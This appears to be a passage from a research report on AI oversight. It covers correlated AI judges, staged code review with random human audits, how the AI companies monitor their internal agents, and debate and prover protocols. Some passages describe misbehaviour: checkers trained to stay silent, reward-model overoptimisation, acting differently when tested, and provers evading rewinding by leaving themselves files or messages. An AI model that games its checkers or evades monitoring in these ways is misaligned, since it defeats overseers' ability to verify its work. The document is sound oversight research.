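The first factor is the fraction of accepted attempts that are correct, and the second is the chance that the verifier accepts anything at all. Suppose the coding agent solves a task on 20% of attempts, and the tests accept 95% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones:

| Attempts | At least one is correct | The submitted program is correct |
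|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 19% |
| 5 | 67% | 56% |
| 10 | 89% | 67% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 70% |

Extra attempts cannot raise the limit, but cutting the tests' false acceptance rate from 10% to 5% would raise it from 70% to 83%. With the original tests, the limit is 16% on a harder task that the agent solves only 2% of the time.

More attempts can even do harm if a wrong program is worse for the company than no program. Early attempts solve the easy tasks, so later attempts mostly turn failures on hard tasks into wrong programs that pass. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten. In mathematics, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that measured accuracy was lower with manual checking than with automatic checking, and that drawing more samples did not close the gap.

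Asking more judges about each answer helps only if they make different mistakes. In Iyengar's analysis, a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. Replacing a single judge call with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5% and of correct answers by only 3%, and final accuracy hardly changed. On GPQA, nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and improved final accuracy by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points, with larger gains when there were more attempts.

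### Can AI checking make systems less safe?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that using AI to verify AI "manufactures false confidence", because the verifier has the same blind spots as the system it checks. Companies would see good metrics and deploy more AI while undetected faults built up, so measured safety would rise even as actual safety fell.

Suppose an engineer who reads everything misses two of the ten dangerous changes that arrive each month. The company replaces her with nine checkers, any of which can stop a change. Each misses about 30% of dangerous changes, so if their errors were independent, only about one in 50,000 would get past all nine. But their errors overlap, and 8% get past all nine. Per change, the checkers are still safer than the engineer, who missed 20%. But if the company relies on the independent estimate and ships five times as many changes, four dangerous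 ones get through each month instead of two, and its metrics don't record them.

There is good evidence for this overconfidence. Kohli's unanimous panels were wrong far more often than independence would predict, and Goel's judges favoured models like themselves. But when Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, weaker models scored too high and stronger models scored too low. A company that checks its newest model with an older one might therefore underrate the new model, at least on honest mistakes. These tests do not cover models that hide flaws on purpose.

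The experiments that show true quality falling as measured quality rises involve training against the checker. In some of Eisenstein's runs, the policy's training reward kept rising while the larger reward model's score fell. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members came from different initial training runs. A separately trained language model detected more of the decline than the larger reward model, which had learned from the same human comparisons as the ensembles.

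No comparable experiment shows the whole sequence in a company, in which good metrics lead to less human review and then to more harm. A study of a software company by He found that reviewers were less attentive, but it found no rise in reversals or repairs. An answer key also confirmed Weaver's gains. The economic argument is therefore most convincing where a company trains its models against the same checkers it uses to measure safety, or cuts human review based on a calculation that assumes the checkers' errors are independent.

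### How much the remedies help

Using judges from different developers did little to reduce the correlation between them in Kohli's panel. The average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. Nine judges would be worth 2.0 independent ones at a correlation of 0.44 and 2.2 at 0.39. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

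Mixing the models that write the answers also helps less than expected, for a similar reason. Iyengar calculated that combining two models on mathematics problems would add five percentage points if they failed independently, but the actual gain was 1.6 points.

Better weighting gave very different results in the two main studies, Kohli and Weaver. The stable methods that Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when they could use the correct answers to set the weights. A likely reason for the difference is that Kohli's judges were all about equally good, with error rates between 28% and 36%, while the success rates of Weaver's verifiers differed by up to 37.5 percentage points. Weighting can shift influence from bad verifiers to good ones, but it doesn't help when all of them have missed the same fact.

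Giving the checkers different evidence might reduce their shared errors. One could read the code change, another could trace where its data goes, and a third could see only the specification. Kohli's judges all read the same text, so the panel's results don't show how much this would help.

Executable tests offer a different kind of evidence because they check what a program does, not how convincing it looks, but they still miss some errors. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Iyengar used an extended set of tests to find wrong programs that the original tests had passed. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o. A stronger model's failures are probably closer to correct, so they pass tests that catch cruder mistakes. The company would have to measure how often its tests accept wrong programs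 for every new agent, and an engineer would have to extend the tests when they missed too many. If the agent writes its own tests and misreads the task, it can make the same mistake in both the program and the tests.

The company can also use disagreement within a pool to decide which items the engineer should check. Kohli's panel was right on 91% of unanimous items and 63% of disputed ones. If a person had settled every dispute correctly, only the 29 unanimous mistakes would have remained, but that person would have had to read 681 of the 1,000 items.

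## AI screening with human review of a fraction

Staged review is meant to send the engineer a much smaller share of the items than the two thirds that Kohli's panel disputed. AI checkers examine every code change and flag the suspicious ones. The engineer reviews the flagged changes, and the rest go live without her review. This saves her more time when the checkers flag fewer changes, but any harmful change they miss goes live.

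### How many changes reach the engineer

Let $q$ be the share of changes that are bad. A checker's hit rate $h$ is the share of bad changes that it flags, and its false-alarm rate $a$ is the share of good changes that it flags. The escalation rate is then

$$e=qh+(1-q)a.$$

Suppose a company's agents write 10,000 changes a month, 1% of them are bad, and a single checker has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The checker flags 90 of the 100 bad changes and 495 of the 9,900 good ones. The engineer reviews only these 585 changes, a fraction $e$ of about 5.9% of the total, so she can cover $1/e$, or about 17, times as many changes as she could by reading them all.

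Good changes make up 85% of the engineer's reviews. As long as the checker flags bad changes more often than good ones, $e$ exceeds $a$ and the gain stays below $1/a$, which is 20 here. The false-alarm rate therefore limits the gain much as the trusted share does in Amdahl's law. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% would raise the gain from 17 to 53. Raising the hit rate from 90% to 99% would lower the gain slightly, to 16.8, because she would have nine more bad changes to review.

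This calculation assumes that flagged changes take no longer to review than others. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on OpenAI's AI code reviewer, Trębacz (2025) describes several times when she thought one of the reviewer's comments on her code was wrong and realised only after an hour's work that it was right. If every flagged change took an hour to review instead of twelve minutes, the gain would drop from 17 to 3.4.

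### When more checkers mean less throughput

If five independent checkers examine each change and any of them can escalate it, all five miss only one bad change in 100,000. But at least one of them flags a good change with probability $1-0.95^5$, or about 23%. The engineer must then review about 23% of all changes, and her gain falls from 17 to 4.3. With fifty checkers she would review 92% of them. Each extra checker makes the system slower under this rule, whereas extra processors in Amdahl's formula eventually stop helping but don't slow the system down.

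The company can avoid this by escalating a change only when several checkers flag it:

| Rule for escalating | Bad changes flagged | Good changes flagged | Share escalated | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 90% | 5% | 5.9% | 17 |
| Any of five | 99.999% | 22.6% | 23.4% | 4.3 |
| At least two of five | 99.95% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 31 |
| At least three of five | 99.1% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 90 |

These figures assume that the checkers make errors independently. Suppose instead that 8% of bad changes get past every checker and 4% of good changes trigger all of them, while each checker's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same. Requiring three flags then catches 92% of bad changes and gives a gain of about 20 instead of 90. Escalating on any flag also catches 92%, with a gain of about 10.

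In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider rules of this kind for checkers that learn from rewards. They warn that a checker may learn to leave the work to the others, and that checkers which influence one another can set off a cascade of false alarms. They suggest rewarding only flags that contribute to a correct verdict, but acknowledge that it can be hard to tell which flags did.

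### Errors that nobody flagged

The engineer learns from her reviews how many flags were right, but not how many bad changes the checker missed. Suppose she finds 90 bad changes among 585 flagged ones. She would see this if there were 100 bad changes and the checker caught 90% of them, and almost exactly the same if there were 200 and it caught 45%. Ten bad changes would have gone live in the first case and 110 in the second, and she cannot tell which case she is in by studying the flagged changes more closely.

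Agarwal and colleagues propose random review to cover this blind spot. A judge, who can be a person, reviews every flagged answer and also reviews each unflagged answer with a fixed probability $\rho$. A random draw decides which unflagged answers to review after the models have finished writing and flagging, and neither model sees the result. Some errors therefore still reach the judge even if the checker never flags anything.

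Because the reviewed answers include every flagged one but only a few of the others, they are not a representative sample. The correction is to count each randomly reviewed answer $1/\rho$ times. If the engineer finds $B_f$ bad changes among the flagged ones and $B_r$ in the random reviews, she estimates the total number as

$$\hat B=B_f+\frac{B_r}{\rho}.$$

A bad change that the checker missed enters the sample with probability $\rho$ and is then weighted by $1/\rho$, so on average it counts once. The estimate is therefore unbiased with respect to the engineer's verdicts, but it excludes flaws she would overlook.

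The price of a low review rate is high variance. At $\rho=0.02$, she reviews about 188 extra changes a month. If ten bad changes escaped the checker, there is an 82% chance that she finds none of them and estimates a total of 90. There is a 17% chance that she finds exactly one, which counts as 50 and brings the estimate to 140. The true total is 100. In general, if $m$ bad changes escaped, the standard deviation of the estimate is

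$$\sqrt{\frac{m(1-\rho)}{\rho}}.$$

The table shows how the review rate affects her workload and the estimate when $m=10$.

| Random review rate | Extra reviews per month | Gain | Standard deviation of the estimate | Chance of finding no escaped change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17.1 | no estimate | 100% |
| 2% | 188 | 12.9 | 22 | 82% |
| 5% | 471 | 9.5 | 14 | 60% |
| 10% | 942 | 6.6 | 9.5 | 35% |
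| 50% | 4,708 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 0.1% |

Reviewing a small fraction of changes can still reveal a serious failure of the checker. At a 2% review rate, the engineer would find two or more escaped changes in 65% of months when 110 escape, but in fewer than 2% of months when ten do.

For a more precise estimate, she has to pool many months of results. To bring the standard deviation of her estimate down to half the number of escaped changes, she needs to find about four of them. If one in 942 unflagged changes is bad, that takes roughly 3,800 random reviews, or 750 hours. As with other random audits, the number of reviews needed does not grow with the company's output, so a company that produces more changes can review a smaller fraction of them.

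She can also get a more precise estimate from the same number of reviews by checking riskier changes more often and dividing each result by its probability of selection. Suppose the riskiest tenth of the unflagged changes contains eight of the ten bad ones. If she uses half of her 188 random reviews on that tenth, the estimate's standard deviation drops from 22 to 16. But each bad change found among the supposedly safe ones counts as 90 bad changes, so a poor risk score could make the estimate worse.

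Random sampling is a particularly inefficient way to measure the hit rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a sample of 100 items with only two defects, where missing one changes the measured hit rate by 50 percentage points. If reviewers instead take 40 items each from the routine, borderline and defective groups, missing one defect changes the hit rate by only 2.5 points. They then reweight the results to match the groups' real proportions.

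Collecting 40 real defects may take a long time, but a company can plant its own. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the share of planted defects that get past both the AI checkers and the human reviewers. They cite American airports, where the security agency projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds. With 100 planted defects, a company could measure a hit rate of 90% with a standard deviation of three percentage points. However, planted defects may be easier to find than real ones, and Pistillo and colleagues note that people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

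### Why a trained checker may stop flagging

Random review is also useful if developers train the checker. Suppose a checker gains a point for each correct flag and loses one for each false alarm. In the example above, only 15% of flags are correct, so the checker loses points on average when it flags, and training pushes it towards flagging nothing. A better coding agent makes the problem worse because it leaves fewer errors to catch.

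This happened in one of Agarwal's experiments, in which researchers trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 7 billion parameters. One copy either wrote a program or declined the task. The other, the checker, either tried to write a test that would expose a bug in the program or stayed silent. Under one fixed set of rewards, the checker received a small reward for staying silent about correct programs and no penalty for staying silent about wrong ones. Midway through training, it was staying silent 99.7% of the time.

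With random review, both models can lose points when a reviewer finds an error the checker missed. But if the checker never flags anything, a wrong answer is penalised only with probability $\rho$, so to deter the writer, the penalty must be more than $1/\rho$ times what it gains from a convincing wrong answer. At a 2% review rate, that is more than fifty times the gain. Wang and colleagues' experiment with rare checks on a reward model suggests that a few very large penalties can make training erratic. A review rate that is affordable for measurement may therefore be too low for training.

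If the checker sends mostly good answers to a judge who sometimes marks them as bad by mistake, good answers may receive more penalties than bad ones. Agarwal and colleagues show that random review alone does not rule this out.

The experiments did not test random review. Benchmark tests checked every program during training, so no answers went unreviewed. The experiments tested a different remedy, a controller that switched among eight sets of rewards as the two models changed. With this controller, wrong programs fell from 62% to 29% of all outputs, while they stayed at about 60% with fixed rewards.

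Part of this improvement came from declining difficult tasks. When forced to attempt the tasks it had declined, the model failed 86% of them, compared with 58% of all tasks, so it tended to decline tasks it was more likely to fail. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, it produced wrong programs for 57% of tasks, compared with 84% for a model trained with simple fixed rewards. But it also solved fewer tasks overall. Each method had only one training run, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

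### AI code review in practice

OpenAI's work on AI code review began with CriticGPT, a model that criticised short pieces of code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted bugs into programs and then rated, on scales of one to seven, whether each critique caught the inserted bug, covered all the clear and severe problems, and avoided invented bugs and trivial complaints. A long critique tends to score well on the first two criteria because it mentions more possible faults, but it also gives the reader more to check.

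The company's current reviewer has to limit that burden. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025), a post with the same title as the talk, reports that it examines every change in OpenAI's internal code. In October 2025, it also handled more than 100,000 changes a day from outside users. According to the post, CriticGPT was unsuitable for this work because its designers had built it for simpler tasks. The new reviewer can read the whole codebase and run programs. In the team's tests, these abilities helped a GPT-5 model find more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms.

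Trębacz and colleagues decided to accept more missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, since developers ignore a noisy tool. If $p$ is the probability that a comment is correct, they consider it worth showing when

$$p\,C_{\text{saved}}-C_{\text{check}}-(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}>0.$$

Here $C_{\text{saved}}$ is the damage that a correct comment prevents, $C_{\text{check}}$ is the effort of checking the comment, and $C_{\text{false}}$ is the additional damage from a false alarm. Suppose checking takes ten minutes and a false alarm wastes another five. A comment on a bug that would waste an hour is worth showing if it has at least a 23% chance of being right. For a bug that would waste twenty minutes, the threshold is 60%. A reviewer that follows this rule therefore withholds comments on many minor bugs that it rates as fairly likely.

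The priorities are reversed when a checker scores programs during training, because nobody has to read its false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues therefore allow these checkers to be oversensitive. They advise against using the same checker for both training and review, partly because a coding model trained to satisfy the reviewer could learn to write overcautious or stylised code that is harder to review.

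The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If people read only those changes, they could cover at most 2.8 times as many changes as before. Authors alter their code after 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. More than 80% of developers' reactions to comments are positive.

These figures show that developers find many of the comments useful, but they do not measure how often the reviewer is right. A developer may accept a mistaken comment or reject a correct one. OpenAI hired experienced engineers to grade comments, and Trębacz found that even they had trouble grading comments on code they did not maintain.

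The figures also do not show how many bugs the reviewer misses. One test measured how many known problems it found, but an earlier AI reviewer had found those problems and people had confirmed them, so the test leaves out bugs that both versions miss. In the same test, giving the reviewer less computation reduced its performance more on AI-written code than on human-written code. Codex and its reviewer are the same underlying model, which makes shared errors likely. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer changes now need a later bug fix, which is a better sign of real benefit, but they give no number.

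Trębacz says some developers have started to rely on the AI review to verify their code. This could remove the human check without anyone deciding to remove it.

Most developers in a recent survey used AI to help with their own reviews rather than to decide which changes to skip. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of respondents used AI to understand changes or guide their review, 25% used it to direct their attention within a change, and only 13% used it to prioritize changes awaiting review. When AI tools had posted comments on a change, 89% checked whether the comments were valid, so the comments save time only if checking them is quicker than finding the faults unaided.

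### How much people review at AI companies

Human review is much rarer when companies monitor the AI agents they use internally. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, estimate that people at OpenAI and Anthropic examine less than 0.01% of what these agents do. For OpenAI, they cite the company's March 2026 post on monitoring its coding agents. The post implies that monitors escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of the agents' work sessions.

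The estimate for Anthropic combines the company's report on the pace of AI development with its August 2026 risk report. AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, so the weekly total must be between 50 and 100 million. People review about 50 transcripts a week, at most 0.0001% of the total. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

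The percentages show how far a staged system can reduce human work, but not how much of the companies' code people review, because these monitors look for harmful or unwanted behaviour by agents. Reviewing all 100,000 flagged transcripts at twelve minutes each would take people 20,000 hours a week. Anthropic instead uses automated filters and AI summaries to select about one flagged transcript in 2,000 for human review.

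Each additional stage can discard real problems. If the monitor catches 90% of problems, the filter keeps 90% of those, and the person recognises 90% of what remains, the system finds 73%. Anthropic wrote in its risk report, as quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summaries and human review. All 50 transcripts come from those the monitors flagged, so reviewing them cannot reveal what the monitors missed.

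### Is human review holding back software development?

In the study of 802 developers by He and colleagues, the company got past the limit on its reviewers' time by having people review a smaller share of changes. Merged changes per engineer nearly doubled by the tenth month after the company set its target. The share of changes reviewed by people fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. If reviewers had been a fixed bottleneck, faster coding would have lengthened their queue without increasing the number of finished changes.

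The evidence that AI raised output is fairly strong. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept growing with further use. But developers chose when to start and how much to use it, so the exact effect is uncertain. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, and He and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound for the industry.

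The study offers less evidence about why human review declined. Reviewers may have been overloaded, as the doubling of changes per reviewer suggests, or an AI reviewer may have found the obvious faults first, leaving people with nothing to add. Output increased most in newer code repositories, where review may always have been lighter. The rate of reversals and later repairs stayed steady, which could mean that the reduction in review was harmless or that it let through faults that take longer than the study period to appear.

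Commercial data points more directly to a bottleneck, though it is weaker evidence. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis of more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams by the software company Faros AI. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes but completed only 21% more tasks. Review time rose by 91%, the average size of a change by 154% and the number of bugs by 9%. The paper attributes the small increase in completed tasks to a growing review queue.

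Larger changes could explain the longer reviews even if no queue formed. If the averages describe the same changes, review time per line fell by about a quarter. The teams also produced roughly four times as much code per completed task, so AI may have written more code than the tasks needed. Teams that adopt AI heavily may also differ from others in other ways. Causation could also run the other way, since interviews in *Level Up!* suggest that a growing volume of changes may lead developers to adopt AI review.

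Pistillo and colleagues also cite a report from Anthropic that sessions with its Claude models spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. If the waiting time stayed the same, an infinitely fast model would make the sessions only 1.25 times as fast, while removing the wait would make them five times as fast. But human input includes instructions and answers to questions as well as review. One person can also run several sessions at once, so a waiting session doesn't necessarily mean its user is overloaded.

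Bodkin and colleagues found that review rates for AI-assisted and other changes in open-source AI projects differed less than a general shortage of review would suggest. Across 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations, people other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes without detectable AI use, and this rate barely changed from early 2024 onwards. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. This suggests that differences between developers explain the gap better than AI use does.

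Review was much rarer among developers that Bodkin and colleagues call fleet operators. This group's review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-assisted changes, so most of its gap with other developers predates the agents. The rate later fell below 30%, which is consistent with heavy automation displacing human review.

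## Debate as a proof system

In staged review, the engineer still has to read whole code changes. In a debate, two AI systems take opposite sides on a large claim and narrow their disagreement step by step, until she has to judge only the one small point they still dispute. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Much of the later work treats debate as a kind of mathematical proof and studies what a judge with little time can safely conclude from it.

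### From a million cases to one

Suppose the agent's new feature has twenty on/off settings, so it can run in $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, configurations. One AI system, the claimant, claims the program fails in exactly 41,000 of them. A second system, the challenger, disputes this count, and the true number is 40,000. If the engineer needs twelve minutes to check whether one configuration works, checking them all would take her more than a hundred working years.

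Instead, the claimant has to say how many failures occur with the first setting on and how many with it off. These two figures must add up to 41,000, so at least one of them is wrong. The challenger points to a wrong one, and the claimant divides that half by the second setting. After twenty rounds, a single configuration is left:

| Round | Configurations in dispute | Failures claimed | True failures |
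|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,048,576 | 41,000 | 40,000 |
| 1 | 524,288 | 21,000 | 20,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 48 | 41 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The engineer tests that configuration, finds that it works, and rules against the claimant. If the claimant had given the correct count, the challenger would have had no wrong figure to point to, and testing the last configuration would have confirmed the claimant's answer.

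She makes one judgement, and an ordinary program can check the twenty sums. Doubling the number of configurations adds a round but no further judgement. The debaters could also finish in two rounds by dividing the configurations into 1,024 parts each time, but the challenger would then have to find a wrong figure among 1,024.

Irving and colleagues use the same halving to count prime numbers and to check long simulations. A count needs halving because no single case can disprove it. If the claimant had said that the program never fails, the challenger could have won at once by naming one failing configuration.

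The engineer sees only one path through the tree of possible arguments, so her verdict depends on how well the debaters chose it. If only one half is wrong in each round and the challenger identifies it 99% of the time, it gets through all twenty rounds without a mistake only 82% of the time. If both systems wrongly believe that the count is 41,000, neither will dispute it, and the engineer won't see the error.

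### The 2018 theorem

Irving and colleagues measured the power of debate with the classes that computer scientists use to sort problems by difficulty. A judge working alone can settle questions that she can answer in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one AI system supplies evidence, she can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Once a second system may reply, the claimant wins on question $q$ if it can make a statement $x$ that the judge $H$ accepts whatever reply $y$ the challenger gives:

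$$\exists x\,\forall y:\ H(q,x,y)=1.$$

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Finding the perfect move in Go when the number of turns is limited is one such problem. More precisely, the theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal debate gives the correct answer.

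The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and never make a bad move. Its judge is an algorithm that follows its rules without error. Irving and colleagues call the result only an analogy, and they do not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. For human judges, they rely on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say experiments with judges would have to test this claim.

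Irving and colleagues propose using debates to train AI systems, so that developers can later use the systems' answers without running a debate. Training would still produce more debates than people can judge, so they suggest a reward model that predicts the human verdicts. The debaters could then overoptimise against the reward model, as other systems trained on reward models have done.

The theorem limits the judge's computation but does not count how much of the debate she has to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, supplied that count using a method called cross-examination. One debater writes down the result of every step in a computation. The other accepts the record or points to one step that does not follow from its inputs. For a computation made of $s$ elementary yes-or-no operations, the judge reads at most

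$$\log_2 s+3$$

bits. The logarithm is the length of the address that identifies the disputed step, and the other three bits are that step's two inputs and its output. A computation with a million steps takes about 23 bits, and one with a billion takes about 33.

When the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the input, the judge in any protocol must read at least about $\log_2 n$ bits, because a judge who reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each based on the previous ones, can reach at most about $2^\ell$ places. The paper also proves that reading a logarithmic number of bits is enough for essentially every problem that debate can settle efficiently.

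Bits are an imperfect measure of an engineer's time. Anyone can check a single logical operation, but deciding whether a configuration works may take twelve minutes. The written record is also as long as the computation, so the opposing debater has to search all of it for errors.

### Limits on the honest debater

Unlimited computing power is an unrealistic assumption even for the debater arguing for the correct answer. The challenger can find the true counts for twenty settings by running the program about a million times, but for two hundred settings it would need $2^{200}$ runs.

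*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. The protocols also cover AI systems that behave partly at random. The original halving argument for simulations could not handle such systems, because two correct runs of a random system may differ at the midpoint.

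Realistic limits on computation create another difficulty, the obfuscated argument, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. One step in such an argument is wrong, but neither debater can find out which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates this with the question of whether a large number is prime.

Let $N$ be the product of two large secret primes. A dishonest claimant argues that $N$ is prime by making 1,000 statements, each that $N$ has no factor in a particular range. Together, the ranges cover every possible value of $N$'s smallest prime factor, and exactly one of the statements is false. A quick test shows the challenger that $N$ is not prime but does not reveal the factors, and narrowing down the range far enough would amount to factoring $N$. If the challenger guesses, it has a 99.9% chance of attacking a true statement and losing.

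For this question, the challenger could show the judge the quick test, but other questions may have no such shortcut. The challenger could also tell the judge that there is an error it cannot locate. But a dishonest challenger could say the same about a sound argument, and the judge could not tell the two cases apart.

### Replacing the challenger with an estimator

In prover-estimator debate, the prover divides a claim into sub-claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. As *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) summarizes it, the prover then chooses the sub-claim whose probability it considers most wrong, and the debate continues from there. The prover is rewarded for exposing bad probabilities and the estimator for giving accurate ones. Unlike earlier forms of debate, this protocol doesn't require anyone to find the error.

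In the prime-number example, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 statements a probability of 99.9%. The expected number of errors is then one, which is enough reason to reject the claim that $N$ is prime. A prover that does not know where the error is cannot find a statement on which the estimator is badly wrong. In a simplified model with $q$ sub-claims per round, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* calculates that if the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the estimator's probability is off by at most $1/q^2$, or one in a million when $q = 1{,}000$.

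The same arithmetic could defeat an honest prover. If a true conclusion depends on 1,000 true statements, a dishonest estimator can deny it while misjudging each statement by only a tenth of a percentage point, and it loses almost nothing for such small errors. The guarantee therefore requires stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims must not change the conclusion much. An argument that needs only most of its 1,000 statements to be true is stable. A line-by-line proof that a program contains no malicious line is unstable, because one false statement overturns it.

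Guan and Hou tried to train language models to play this game. They used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, questions about long passages, and a stronger model as the trusted judge of the final sub-claims. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%, and its probabilities did not improve steadily. The prover's rewards were mostly negative, its behaviour hardly changed during training, and its sub-claims often drifted from the claim they were meant to support.

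Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what reinforcement learning can teach, and do not think it refutes the theory. Their debates were shallow and did not test hidden errors, so larger models might still learn the game. But a theorem about optimal play guarantees only that a winning strategy exists, not that training will find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) therefore argues that learning should be central to the study of scalable oversight.

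### Proofs that need no honest debater

Debate gives the judge help from a capable AI system. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that this requires two equally capable systems with the right incentives, one of which argues for the truth. They instead study proofs in which a single untrusted prover must convince the verifier.

Cryptographers have long had such proofs for computations in which every step has a precise mathematical description. A task that depends on human judgement or a large database has no such description, so researchers represent the person or database as an oracle. Everyone treats the oracle's answers as correct, but nobody can look inside it. In the code example, the engineer is the oracle, and the computation combines her judgements of many small points into an overall result.

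Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no protocol can verify every oracle computation cheaply. If a result depends on a million answers and one false answer can reverse it, a verifier who checks only a few will probably miss the false one. They therefore restrict their main protocols to robust computations. A computation is $\varepsilon$-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers are changed. A prover that wants to support a false output must then falsify more than that fraction, and random checks can find such widespread falsification. The probability that $t$ independent checks all miss it is at most

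$$(1-\varepsilon)^t.$$

If changing the result requires more than 1% of the answers to be false, 300 random checks miss all the false answers with probability at most $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. As with random audits of code changes, the number of checks does not depend on the size of the task. Such audits can miss rare faults, but by definition the result of a robust computation changes only if false answers are common.

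| Share of answers that must be false | Checks for a 5% chance of missing them | Checks for a one-in-a-trillion chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 27,600 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,750 |
| 10% | 29 | 263 |
| 31% | 9 | 75 |

The verifier must also stop the prover from changing its answers after learning which ones she will check. In one protocol by Chen and colleagues, the prover first writes down every question and answer and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. It next proves that the computation, run with those answers, gives the claimed output. The verifier then picks random places in the list, the prover reveals the entries there, and the oracle answers the same questions. If the prover changed the list later, it would no longer match the fingerprint, unless the prover could break the cryptography.

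Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement for tasks based on human judgement, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a single answer is unreliable. They suggest adding redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer, which works to the extent that people make different mistakes. They also describe an oracle whose answers follow a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials disagree at almost every point, so a single random query will almost always expose a false list of answers.

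### Rewinding the prover

Guan and colleagues replace the cryptographic fingerprint with a saved copy of the AI model. Once the prover has fixed its answers, the verifier saves the prover's state and restores it before asking about each entry. Because the restored prover has no memory of earlier questions, it cannot adapt its answers to them. The guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

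The experiments tested the protocol on majority votes. The oracle was the judge from the original debate experiment, a small image classifier that guesses a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. Each computation ran the classifier on many random sets of pixels from one image and reported whether most of its guesses were a given digit. The number of sets ranged from 256 to $2^{26}$, about 67 million.

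The verifier made about 76 oracle queries at every size and had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. So few queries were enough because more than about 31% of the answers had to be false to change a typical result (see the table above). Recomputing the result at the largest size would have taken 840,000 times as many queries.

The verifier saved computing time only on large tasks. With 256 questions, it took about 7,000 times as long as direct recomputation. It became faster than recomputation at about seven million questions, and at 67 million it took 12% as long. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct recomputation at the largest sizes.

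This comparison is unfavorable to the protocol because the researchers had computed the classifier's answers in advance, so each query was a quick table lookup. If an engineer spent twelve minutes on each answer, 76 queries would take about 15 hours. Without the protocol, even the smallest task would take 51 hours, and the largest would take more than 13 million hours.

Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier could have estimated these simple majorities without a prover by sampling answers. The protocol becomes useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses early answers to choose later questions, but the experiment tested neither case. They also selected 50 images with fairly one-sided votes, so the results do not show how many realistic tasks are robust.

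Rewinding fails if the prover can store information somewhere that the verifier does not restore. An AI agent that can write a file or send a message to another running system could leave itself a record of earlier questions. The verifier therefore has to control the agent's whole environment, not only the model. The published analyses also don't count the work of saving and restoring the model, although every restoration copies its state.

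A verifier who does not control the prover's machine needs another method. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) constructs short proofs that a prover can extend after each step of a long task without keeping the whole history. This suits an agent that works with a user for days. The number of oracle checks still depends on $\varepsilon$ and the required security. But every intermediate result that the verifier wants to certify must be robust, not only the final one.

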